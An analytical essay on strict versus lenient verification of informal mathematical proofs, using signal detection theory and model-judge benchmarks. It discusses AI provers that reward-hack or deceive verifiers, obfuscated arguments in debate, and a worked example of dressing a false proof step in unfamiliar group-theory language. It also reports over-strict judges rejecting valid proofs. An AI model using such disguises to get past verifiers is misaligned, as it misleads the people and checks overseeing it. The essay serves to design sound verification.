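# Exploitation of lenient proof checking by persuasive but wrong reasoning

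## What it means to check a proof strictly or leniently

Checking a mathematical proof means deciding whether a written argument establishes the theorem it claims to prove. Journal referees and examiners do this by reading, and language models now do some of it too, often on proofs that other language models wrote. A checker that is too strict will sometimes reject a correct argument because its method or notation is unfamiliar. A more lenient checker would accept more of these arguments, but it could also accept wrong arguments that read well, which an AI system can produce in bulk.

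Two short proofs about prime numbers show the difficulty. Both start from Euclid's theorem that the primes never run out. Euclid takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result has some prime factor, and that factor cannot be on the list, because dividing by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1. Now suppose someone wants to prove more, namely that infinitely many primes have 7 as their last digit:

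> Suppose only finitely many primes end in 7, and let p₁, …, pₖ be the ones other than 7. Let N = 10·p₁·p₂·…·pₖ + 7. None of the pᵢ divides N, since each leaves remainder 7, and 7 does not divide N either. But N ends in 7, so it has a prime factor ending in 7. That factor is neither 7 nor any of the pᵢ, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is true, and every sentence of the proof is fine except "N ends in 7, so it has a prime factor ending in 7". A number can also end in 7 because one factor ends in 3 and another in 9. For example, if the list holds only 17, then N is 177, which is 3 × 59. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2025), whose account of chatbots dates from about 2023, uses this theorem to show how ChatGPT went wrong. The model adapted Euclid's argument and confidently asserted the false step, as a first-year undergraduate might. Buzzard adds that it might well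 try the same argument on the false claim that infinitely many even numbers end in 7.

The correct but odd-looking proof is Hillel Furstenberg's, from 1955, and it proves only Euclid's original theorem:

> A set of integers is called open if it is empty or a union of arithmetic progressions that are infinite in both directions, and closed if its complement is open. Each such progression is both open and closed. Every integer except 1 and −1 is a multiple of some prime. If there were only finitely many primes, the multiples of primes would form a finite union of closed sets, which is closed, so its complement {−1, 1} would be open. But every non-empty open set is infinite, which is a contradiction.

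The proof doesn't factor any number or produce a new prime, so it may look like a trick with definitions to a reader who expects Euclid's argument. It also leaves the reader to confirm that a finite union of closed sets is closed under this unusual definition, which comes down to showing that if two progressions intersect, their intersection is another progression.

A checker should reject the last-digit proof and accept Furstenberg's, but one that judges proofs by their resemblance to known proofs is liable to do the reverse. Both proofs contain an unproved step, so a checker that refuses any unproved step rejects both, and one that assumes every unproved step is correct accepts both. To get both right, the checker has to try to prove the unproved step in each, which is possible only for Furstenberg's.

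### Why an informal proof always leaves something out

Both arguments are informal proofs, written in ordinary language and symbols for a trained reader. As Hales explained in *Formal Proof* (2008), such proofs omit routine logical steps and assume an enormous amount of context. A formal proof states all of this in an artificial language such as Lean, which allows only what Harrison (2008) called "a fixed repertoire of stylized steps", so that a program can check every one.

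Nobody could read a fully explicit proof of anything substantial. Multiplying out (x + y)³ takes one line on paper, but Buzzard notes that the step "put these eight terms in the right order" stands for a great many applications of the basic laws of addition and multiplication. Hales cites a calculation that writing the number 1 in the primitive notation of Bourbaki, a treatise that set out to found mathematics on set theory, would take over 4 trillion symbols.

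Human checkers do not require a proof to be free of gaps. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about how they referee and found that they often leave gaps in proofs on purpose, and that refereeing limits the number of certain kinds of gap in print. Some gaps go unnoticed at first. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a significant gap was found a few months later, and he and Richard Taylor took about a year to repair it. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, calls an argument that looks like a proof to the relevant experts a "simil-proof", and the experts cannot always tell whether a simil-proof is actually a proof.

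It is hard to define precisely when an informal argument is correct. On one view, it is correct if somebody could translate it into a formal system. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call this formal correctness, and distinguish it from epistemic value, meaning how well an argument serves the purposes that proofs have in mathematical practice. For checking, a rougher definition is enough, in which an argument is correct if a competent reader can fill in the missing steps without replacing any of the existing ones. Requiring a formal proof would remove most of the judgement from checking, but translating much of advanced mathematics is still laborious.

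### Two errors, a threshold and discrimination

The prover is the person or AI system that presents an argument for acceptance. The verifier decides whether to accept it, and can be a referee, a program, or a language model, which is then called a model judge or grader. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong argument and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. The more common labels can be confusing because papers use them in opposite senses. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "false positive" for a flawed proof that the verifier accepts, while *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses it for a correct proof that the verifier rejects out of pedantry.

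Suppose the verifier forms some overall score s for how well supported an argument seems, and accepts when s reaches a threshold t. A strict verifier has a high t and a lenient one a low t. Then

- false rejection rate = P(s < t, given that the argument is correct)
- false acceptance rate = P(s ≥ t, given that the argument is wrong)

Lowering the acceptance threshold t never increases false rejections and never reduces false acceptances. Discrimination is how far apart the scores of correct and wrong arguments are. If discrimination is perfect, some threshold brings both error rates to zero. If there is none, correct and wrong arguments have the same distribution of scores, so changing the threshold to lower one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

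Kong and colleagues built a model judge in stages and tested it at each stage on 94 proofs kept out of its training. Their results show both kinds of change.

| Stage (each adds to the one above) | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Training that rewards sound reasons as well as the right verdict | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
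| Repaired, correct proofs in the training data | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Eight separate checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The extra flawed proofs mostly made the judge stricter, so it caught more errors but also rejected more correct proofs. With the repaired proofs, it did better than the base model on both measures, which changing the threshold alone could not have achieved. Requiring eight acceptances out of eight simply raises the threshold. This seems to reject few additional correct proofs, but in a set of 94, a two-point change is only one or two proofs.

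### Three things that pass for leniency

People who ask a verifier to be more lenient may want it to accept larger gaps, accept unfamiliar methods, or spend longer on an argument before rejecting it, and these requests carry different risks.

Accepting larger gaps means letting the prover leave more for the reader to fill in. Model judges already do this without being asked. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) inspected by hand 17 solutions on which their verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. Their verifier was wrong on 13, including 10 where it passed a solution that omitted an important step. They expected little harm to their main results, since most of the 10 used a technique that could plausibly have led to a proof. This gives little reassurance outside a benchmark, because the last-digit proof also uses a promising technique. Arguments in Euclid's style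 do work for some families of primes, such as those one less than a multiple of four.

A false claim in a proof can look like a true one that lacks justification. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its model judge, ProofGrader, often treats a false general claim as "missing justification" and gives partial credit, even though, by the paper's own account, the entire method fails. An example of such a false claim is "N ends in 7, so it has a prime factor ending in 7."

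A verifier can accept unfamiliar methods and still be strict about gaps. Kong and colleagues instruct their judges to do both. Judges should accept a different but valid method and should not penalise unusual lemmas or a changed order of steps. They should also count a claim as correct only if the proof adequately justifies it, and judge conservatively where the justification is thin. This combination is right in principle, but it gets harder to apply as the method becomes less familiar, since a verifier who knows no topology cannot tell whether "a finite union of closed sets is closed" is a routine remark or the place where the argument breaks.

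Giving an argument more time does not change the standard it must meet. Sun built a judge that splits a proof into steps, marks each one "open", and then tries to write it out in finer detail. The judge marks a step "verified" only if it can fill in the detail and every outside theorem has a source or a proof. It marks a step "flawed" only if it finds a specific error and confirms it on re-examination. If it cannot complete a hard step, the step stays open. The judge accepts the proof only when every step is verified, and rejects it after five resumptions in a row without progress.

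In one author's small trial on 21 research-level proofs, this judge rejected all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones. An ordinary judge that read the whole text at once accepted 2 of the invalid proofs. One of the valid proofs that this judge rejected relied on a certain group being linear (roughly, a group of matrices). Specialists take this for granted, but the general definition does not guarantee it, and the judge would not assume it. More time could not have helped, because the judge could not have inferred the convention from the definition.

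Only larger gaps and unknown methods, then, change what a verifier will accept. Extra time changes how many correct arguments pass, provided the verifier uses it for checking and the prover doesn't use it for repeated attempts.

### The correct proofs that strict judges reject

The argument for leniency is based on false rejections, which AdvancedMathBench (July 2026) sorts by cause. Its verification part contains 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam problems. Kong and colleagues favoured proofs on which a model judge gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated checks, so the collection leans towards hard cases. Experts read each proof to the end and marked both fatal errors and "recoverable" ones, such as notation slips.

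The more common cause is that the judge is too strict and rejects a valid proof because it omits a conventional intermediate step, handles a boundary case by an equivalent convention, or has a flaw in presentation. In the benchmark's example, the judge fails a stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

In an interpretation mismatch, the judge settles on one reading of an object or convention and rejects an equivalent one. In the example, the object is the Borel sets, the family of sets of real numbers built by starting from intervals and repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The judge expected the proof to start from open intervals, which leave out their endpoints, but the proof started from closed intervals, which include them. Both starting points yield the same family because each kind of interval can be built from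 the other. The open interval from a to b is the union of the closed intervals from a + 1/n to b − 1/n for larger and larger n, and the closed interval from a to b is the intersection of the open intervals from a − 1/n to b + 1/n.

A lower threshold would have let that proof through, but the judge's main error was its failure to recognize that the two constructions agree. Elsewhere the choice between open and closed matters. Any union of open sets is open, but an infinite union of closed sets need not be closed, which is why Furstenberg's contradiction depends on the union being finite. A judge that had learned to accept every swap of "closed" for "open" would miss a real error there.

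GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, about one in five. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to over-strictness and none to interpretation mismatch. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs, 12 because of over-strictness and 5 because of mismatch. But it accepted 251 flawed proofs, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5, which suggests that a lower threshold also lets more flawed proofs through.

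These counts support leniency about conventional omissions much more than leniency about strange methods, perhaps only because exam problems seldom call for a method unfamiliar to a strong model. The acceptance figures also need careful reading, because the benchmark counts a proof as valid only if the experts found no error of either kind, so a sound argument with a slip counts as flawed. In 11 of GPT-5.5's 112 false acceptances, the marked defect was a reference to the wrong earlier step or lemma, and the mathematics was correct. A sensible referee would have accepted many of those proofs and asked for a correction.

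### Mistake, habit and deception

A wrong proof may be the result of reward hacking, which in AI safety means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. A prover that is rewarded in training for every accepted proof is reward hacking if it learns to write whatever its verifier tends to accept, whether or not the mathematics is right.

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Getting a proof checker to accept a particular wrong conclusion, such as that a piece of software is safe to run, might directly serve those aims.

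The false step in the last-digit proof could have several explanations. The author may have made an honest mistake, remembering Euclid's argument without testing whether it applies here. The author may instead be a model that learned in training to pass quickly over a proof's weakest step, because such proofs were accepted more often. It would then have no plan to mislead, and perhaps nothing in it marks the step as false. Or the author may have worked out that 177 is 3 × 59, seen that the step fails, and written it anyway to get the proof accepted. Only this last case is deliberate deception. Reward hacking can produce the habit in the second case without any deception, and a misaligned system can still make honest mistakes.

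An honest mistake, a rewarded habit and deception may all produce the same text. Kong and colleagues tell their proof-writing models to say when they are unsure of a step, which helps when a prover has doubts and reports them. A false step stated confidently could still have any of the three causes. The cause hardly matters when judging a single proof, because the step is false regardless. But the causes should be easier to distinguish across many proofs from one prover. Honest mistakes should occur mostly where the mathematics is hard for the prover, and errors from rewarded habits where the verifier is weak. Deceptive errors might also occur where the verifier is weak, or they might appear only in the few proofs whose conclusions are useful to the prover, in which case counting errors would be a poor way to find them.

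## What a lower threshold costs when arguments are selected to pass

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of a verifier's threshold and its discrimination. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for instance by asking listeners whether they had heard a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's other uses. Proof checking has the same form, because the verifier must give a yes-or-no verdict on imperfect evidence.

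### Putting numbers on threshold and discrimination

Wrong arguments vary in how sound they look, and so do correct ones. In the simplest version of the theory, the scores s of each kind follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both curves have the same width. Set the scale so that wrong arguments score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average score of correct arguments is then the discrimination, written d′. If the verifier accepts whenever s reaches the threshold t, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

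- false acceptance rate a = 1 − Φ(t)
- false rejection rate r = Φ(t − d′)

Φ(x) rises as x rises, so lowering t always raises a and lowers r.

It is often more useful to measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, as c = t − d′/2. A strict verifier has a positive c and a lenient one a negative c. Anyone who knows a verifier's two error rates can work backwards to both numbers. If z(q) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share q below it, then

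- d′ = z(1 − r) − z(a)
- c = −½ [z(1 − r) + z(a)]

The table gives some values. Its first row is Stanislaw and Todorov's own worked example.

| Discrimination d′ | Threshold t | c | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

With a d′ of 2, a verifier can bring either error down to 6.7%, but getting both there takes a d′ of 3.

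Instructions may move the threshold without improving discrimination. According to research that Stanislaw and Todorov cite, the way a court defines reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Telling a model judge to be open-minded about strange proofs could easily have the same effect. The wording of a submission can too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that plausible explanations lowered the threshold (c) on average, with no clear change in discrimination (d′).

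Kong and colleagues trained their judge in stages. By the formulas, the extra flawed proofs raised c from about 0.1 to about 0.3 and left d′ at about 1.0, and the repaired proofs then raised d′ to about 1.6.

Asking a judge for more votes on the same argument helps only up to a point, because extra votes average out the judge's inconsistency but can't remove a mistake it makes every time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, which they chose for being relatively weak, vote repeatedly on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. They set the threshold so that the model rejected at most 5% of the correct solutions. It rejected 41.4% of the wrong solutions with 16 votes per solution and 39.7% with 64.

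All of this assumes bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful, and yes-or-no verdicts alone cannot test it. If the assumption fails, the exact figures change but the trade-off remains.

### How many accepted arguments are correct

The two error rates do not settle how far to trust an acceptance, because this also depends on how many of the submitted arguments were correct in the first place. Call that share p. Of all submissions, a share p(1 − r) are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted. By Bayes' rule,

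correct share of accepted arguments = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

In an invented case, 200 of 1,000 claims are true and 800 are false. Every true claim comes with a correct argument and every false claim with a wrong one, though in reality a true claim can also come with a wrong argument, as in the last-digit proof. A strict verifier with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 40% accepts 120 correct arguments and 40 wrong ones, so 75% of what it accepts is correct. A lenient verifier with a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10% accepts 180 correct arguments and 160 wrong ones, so about 53% of what it accepts is correct.

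Under Bayes' rule, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − r)/a, which is 12 for the strict verifier and 4.5 for the lenient one. If the odds start at 1 to 4, acceptance by the strict verifier raises them to 3 to 1, while acceptance by the lenient verifier raises them to barely better than even.

The additional acceptances are worse than the 53% suggests. If the lenient verifier accepts everything the strict one does, it also accepts 180 more arguments, of which only 60 are correct. Leniency is then worthwhile only if accepting a correct argument gains more than twice as much as accepting a wrong one loses.

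The example somewhat favors leniency because the lenient verifier also discriminates slightly better between correct and wrong arguments. Its error rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.12, compared with about 1.90 for the strict verifier. If the strict verifier only lowered its threshold until it accepted 20% of wrong arguments, it would still reject about 14.5% of correct ones.

The best threshold depends on how common wrong arguments are. It lies where the two curves cross after scaling each by how common its category is and by what is at stake, a rule that *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* applies to animals sorting stimuli into two categories. For bell curves of equal width, if accepting a correct argument gains G and accepting a wrong one loses L, the best threshold is

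c = (1/d′) · ln[(1 − p)L / (pG)]

With d′ = 1.9 and G equal to L, the best threshold is c = 0.73 when 20% of arguments are correct, which is close to the strict verifier's actual 0.70. If only 5% are correct, the best threshold rises to 1.55. A prover that submits many wrong arguments lowers p, the share that are correct, which is a reason to make the verifier stricter.

### Ten attempts at every claim

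So far each claim has had only one argument. An AI prover can easily write another when the verifier rejects the first, and this is the simplest form of selection pressure, meaning any process that favours arguments because the verifier accepts them. (Training a prover against a verifier is a stronger form.)

Suppose a claim counts as proved once the verifier accepts any one of k attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The verifier then accepts a true claim with probability 1 − rᵏ and a false claim with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. For the same 1,000 claims, the results are:

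| Attempts per claim | Strict: true claims accepted | Strict: false claims accepted | Strict: correct share | Lenient: true claims accepted | Lenient: false claims accepted | Lenient: correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 40 | 75% | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| 3 | 187 | 114 | 62% | 200 | 390 | 34% |
| 10 | 200 | 321 | 38% | 200 | 714 | 22% |

With one attempt per claim, the lenient verifier accepts 60 more true claims than the stricter one, but also 120 more false ones. With ten attempts, both verifiers accept practically every true claim, so leniency no longer helps, and the lenient verifier accepts 393 more false claims. Retries remove the benefit of leniency because the prover of a true claim can try again after a false rejection, whereas a false claim gets through if the verifier accepts any one attempt.

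Leniency is meant to let more true claims pass, and a few retries under the strict verifier do this better. With three attempts per claim, the strict verifier accepts more true claims and fewer false ones than the lenient verifier does with a single attempt.

Retries also make acceptance weaker evidence that a claim is true. After ten attempts, acceptance by the strict verifier multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2.5 instead of 12, and acceptance by the lenient verifier multiplies them by only 1.1. With unlimited attempts, either verifier would eventually accept everything, and 20% of accepted claims would be true, the same share as before any checking.

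Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in computer programs. They had language models write solutions to short coding problems, used each benchmark's standard tests as the verifier, and used a much larger set of tests to find out which passing programs were correct. Across a whole set of problems, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. This happened because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. On any single problem, retrying does not change the chance that an accepted program is correct, because each attempt is independent. A false claim is the extreme case of a hard problem, since no attempt at proving it can be correct.

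Stroebl and colleagues then gave each model 1 point for a correct program, deducted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even when computing time was not counted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The exact limits may not carry over to proofs. The models date from 2024 or earlier. For some of them, false acceptances rose much more slowly, so the best limit was far higher, especially when the penalty was small.

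Limiting attempts also requires counting them. A prover with access to a similar judge could test its arguments in private and submit only one that passes. The official verifier would receive a single submission and could not determine how many arguments the prover had already tried.

### Rejections that retries cannot undo

These figures hold only if each attempt has an independent chance of being accepted. Stroebl and colleagues treat false rejections as the lesser problem because the prover can generate more solutions. They grant that this fails if the verifier rejects every correct solution, but were unsure whether that happens in practice. It could happen when the checker doesn't know the method used. For example, a checker who knows no topology may reject Furstenberg's proof for the same reason each time the prover submits it.

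Suppose all the false rejections in the example are like this. The strict verifier always rejects the arguments for 80 of the 200 true claims, the lenient verifier always rejects those for 20, and each always accepts the rest. After ten attempts, the strict verifier has accepted 120 true claims and 321 false ones, and the lenient verifier has accepted 180 true claims and 714 false ones. The lenient verifier's advantage on true claims stays at 60, however many retries the prover gets.

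The case for leniency is strongest here. Even here, though, the number of extra false claims accepted for each extra true one rises with the number of attempts, from two to between six and seven. The verifier can't offer those attempts only to provers with correct arguments, because it can't identify those provers.

There is some evidence that a judge can repeatedly reject the same correct solution. Nie and colleagues collected 16 votes from gpt-oss-120b on each of 100 correct Putnam solutions. The threshold they derived from these votes implies that the model rejected at least two of the solutions all 16 times. But the model was voting on the same text each time, and a prover can rewrite its argument between attempts. If the judge objected to an omitted conventional step, as judges did in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, the prover could include it in the next attempt.

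Rewriting helps less when the method is unfamiliar. The prover can add definitions and prove the background facts, but the verifier still has to follow them. A lower threshold might let a correct argument of this kind pass, but it would also apply to every argument that uses familiar methods, for which a retry would have been enough.

### Which error to limit

In practice, a model judge's acceptance may only send an argument on to an expert. The cost of leniency is then mainly the expert's time, which Nie and colleagues measure as the number of reviews for each correct argument that the verifier keeps. The verifier passes on a share p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a of all submissions, and p(1 − r) of these are correct. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives, in their notation,

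reviews per correct argument kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)]

As before, p is the share of submitted arguments that are correct. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of wrong arguments that the verifier rejects, so 1 − TNR is the false acceptance rate a. FNR, the false negative rate, is the false rejection rate r. The 1 stands for the correct argument, and the fraction is the number of wrong arguments the expert reads along with it. The total equals 1 divided by the share of accepted arguments that are correct, as given by Bayes' rule.

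With 20% of arguments correct and one attempt each, an expert does 1.3 reviews per correct argument under the strict verifier and 1.9 under the lenient one, a difference that hardly matters. If only 1% are correct, as might happen with hard open problems, the expert does about 9 reviews per correct argument under the strict verifier and about 23 under the lenient one.

A very strict verifier could reduce the number of reviews by discarding most of the correct arguments, so reducing reviews cannot be the only aim. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed handling two competing errors by setting a limit on one and then making the other as small as possible. Nie and colleagues limit false rejections, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and losing one may mean losing a discovery. Within that limit, they try to reject as many wrong arguments as possible.

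Radiologists work in a similar way. They disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they used different thresholds. Stanislaw and Todorov report that radiologists then learned to screen all the images with a lenient threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one.

If a verifier is poor at telling correct arguments from wrong ones, a tight limit on false rejections leaves the expert with many wrong arguments to review. A verifier with a d′ of 1.9 that may reject only 5% of correct arguments has to accept about 40% of wrong ones. If 1% of submissions are correct, the expert reviews roughly 43 arguments for each correct one kept. A d′ of 3 would reduce false acceptances to about 9% and reviews to about 10 per correct argument.

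Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the votes on the 100 correct solutions to set a threshold for new ones, with a margin for sampling error. Under a 5% limit on false rejections, even a unanimous vote against a solution was not enough to reject it, so the judge passed all 58 wrong solutions on to the expert. Under a 10% limit, it rejected 17 of the 58, along with 1 of 50 correct solutions. Their method, which checks suspected errors one at a time, filtered out far more wrong solutions at the same limits.

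When the verifier's acceptance is final, no later check can catch a false acceptance, so false acceptances are the errors to limit. The limit should apply to each claim rather than to each attempt. To accept no more than 5% of false claims over ten independent attempts, a verifier can accept only about 0.5% of wrong arguments on each attempt. With a d′ of 1.9, this means raising the threshold t from 1.64 to 2.57, where the verifier rejects about 75% of correct arguments on any one attempt. Over ten attempts, however, it rejects only about 6% of true claims, compared with 40% for the strict verifier with one attempt. About 83% of the claims it accepts are true.

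If attempts are independent, allowing more of them is a reason to raise the threshold. But extra attempts don't help an unfamiliar argument that fails for the same reason each time, and it would then have to meet an even higher threshold.

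## The argument that unfamiliarity can serve as cover

Retries already rescue most correct arguments that use familiar methods, so a verifier could keep its strict threshold for those and lower it only for unfamiliar ones. The case against this compromise has four premises:

1. A verifier that cannot follow an argument judges it partly by signs such as fluency, structure and confidence.
2. A prover can give a wrong argument those signs, and make it look unfamiliar, at little cost.
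3. The prover is under selection pressure to get its arguments accepted.
4. The verifier lowers its threshold for arguments that look unfamiliar.

If all four hold, wrong arguments will gradually come to look unfamiliar. Looking unfamiliar also protects the prover once the error is found, because people may attribute it to the ordinary risks of trying something new.

In 2020 the AI alignment researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a closely related problem, "obfuscated arguments", in debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows some step is wrong but can't say which. The difficulty comes more from the argument's length than from its unfamiliarity, and it doesn't depend on a lenient judge, because a judge who insists on seeing the faulty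 step will side with the dishonest debater.

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, was more hopeful in 2022. He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people can supervise systems that do work they could not do themselves. Furstenberg's proof is a good example, since it took a new idea to invent but takes only minutes to check. The argument is much weaker for a proof in a framework that takes years to learn.

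### Why fairness creates an opening

A verifier that is trying to be fair could end up lowering its threshold for unfamiliar arguments. Suppose its discrimination d′ is 2 for familiar arguments but only 1 for unfamiliar ones, because it can confirm fewer of their steps. Wrong arguments score 0 on average in both cases.

| Type of argument | d′ | Threshold t | Correct arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted |
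|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar, same threshold | 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar, lower threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |

With one threshold for all arguments, the verifier accepts 69% of correct familiar arguments and 31% of correct unfamiliar ones. This disparity is the usual complaint against strict checking. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for unfamiliar arguments removes the disparity, but a wrong argument then has a 31% chance of acceptance if it looks unfamiliar, compared with 7% if it doesn't. As long as the verifier is worse at telling correct from wrong when arguments are unfamiliar, no pair of thresholds can equalise both error rates between familiar and unfamiliar arguments.

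The prover can come to exploit this opening without a plan. Suppose 10% of wrong arguments look unfamiliar at first, and each new batch of wrong arguments has the same mix as those the verifier accepted from the previous batch. The share that look unfamiliar then rises to 34%, 70% and 92% over three rounds. Correct arguments pass at the same rate whether or not they look unfamiliar, so the unfamiliar share among them stays at 10%. After three rounds, an unfamiliar look multiplies the odds that an argument is wrong by about nine, and a verifier that accounted for this would raise its threshold for unfamiliar arguments.

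The example makes three assumptions, each of which could be wrong: that the disguise takes no effort, that it fully hides the difference in quality, and that the verifier never adjusts.

### How well the premises hold

Human readers who can't follow a proof can decline to judge it instead of relying on its fluency. Most model judges must return a verdict, so the first premise is more plausible for them. Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations lowered judges' thresholds, which gives the premise some support.

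Even experts may rely on a sign of soundness to decide what to read. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that mathematicians complained in October 2026 that AI laboratories had flooded the field with papers almost impenetrable to human minds. One of these papers was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians thought it worth the effort of reading because it came with a Lean formalisation. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch is probably harmless, but the Lean check that gave readers confidence in the paper did not verify its written proof.

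The second premise, that disguise is cheap, is easy to illustrate. The false step in the last-digit proof was "N ends in 7, so it has a prime factor ending in 7". Here is the same step in more imposing language:

> Call a last digit c generated if every number ending in c has a prime factor ending in c. The powers of 7 end in 7, 9, 3 and 1 in turn, so 7 generates the group of units modulo 10. Hence 7 is generated, and N has a prime factor ending in 7.

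The second sentence is true and standard. The third doesn't follow from it, because the second uses "generates" in its usual sense and the third uses "generated" in the sense invented in the first. One new definition and one true but irrelevant remark could easily lead a reader who knows no group theory to take the third sentence for a routine fact.

It is also a thin disguise, because the definition makes a claim about ordinary numbers, and 177, which is 3 × 59, still refutes it. Any proof of an ordinary theorem has to return to ordinary terms by the end, however strange its middle, so a suspicious reader can start checking there. A prover would find it much harder to keep up an invented framework for hundreds of pages without an obvious contradiction.

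A human author who uses unfamiliarity as cover also risks their reputation. In Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, Buzzard contrasts human authors with models, which he says fill gaps with plausible material and have no reputation to lose. Models have become much better at mathematics since the chatbots he first criticised, but they still have no reputation to protect, and their greater skill, if anything, makes it easier for them to disguise errors convincingly.

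Selection pressure, the third premise, is present whenever developers reward a system for getting proofs accepted or let it retry until one is accepted. It is much weaker for a mathematician who publishes one major proof in a decade. The human cases below can therefore show how unfamiliarity affects readers, but not whether selection makes wrong arguments more unfamiliar.

The remaining premise is that the verifier lowers its threshold for unfamiliar arguments. Model judges don't generally seem to do this by default, and the over-strict ones in Kong and colleagues' benchmark rejected correct proofs for much smaller departures from the expected form. This premise is the easiest of the four to remove, because it describes a policy that the verifier's designer can choose not to adopt.

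### Four objections

Unfamiliarity may make checkers more suspicious rather than more lenient. In January 2026, Lean users criticised a claimed formalisation of a Navier–Stokes result in a discussion preserved in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*. One user noticed that the code placed no condition on a solution's domain, so a "solution" could be defined on an empty set of points, where any requirement about every point holds automatically. In the worked example, such suspicion would remove the advantage of disguise entirely if looking unfamiliar lowered a wrong argument's score by one point, because the disguised argument would then pass 7% of the time, the same as an undisguised one.

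But most claims don't attract volunteers the way famous problems do. Suspicion of unfamiliar arguments can also push the prover towards familiar ones. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found around 1999 that a key lemma in a paper he had written in 1993 was wrong, although other mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. A wrong argument is most likely to get past a verifier like that if it looks familiar. Wrong arguments should drift towards whatever the verifier examines least, and that will be unfamiliar arguments only if the verifier makes unfamiliarity an advantage.

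A second objection is that leniency can mean giving an unfamiliar argument more time without lowering the standard for accepting it. This defeats the argument as stated, because the verifier then examines a disguised error for longer than an undisguised one. The danger returns if the verifier accepts any argument it hasn't refuted when time runs out. Sun's judge avoids this by rejecting any proof with a step it can't resolve. Allowing more time also means that a prover can submit many strange arguments and use up the time needed to check a correct one.

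Most wrong arguments are honest mistakes, as others may object, but the drift in the worked example happened without anyone looking for a loophole. It needed only variation in how wrong arguments look, a verifier that accepts one look more often, and later arguments modeled on the accepted ones. Intention would affect how fast the drift goes and whether the prover keeps up the disguise when questioned.

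Finally, checkers who are suspicious of strange proofs will ignore some correct ones. The people harmed most are likely to be outsiders who have no other way to get a hearing.

However, strictness does not always have this effect. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, in roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could check it, but the organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Few arguments could be less familiar to a human reader, yet this one passed about the strictest verifier available. An outsider who has an informal proof and cannot formalise it is in a worse position, as Kurt Heegner was.

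### Heegner's proof

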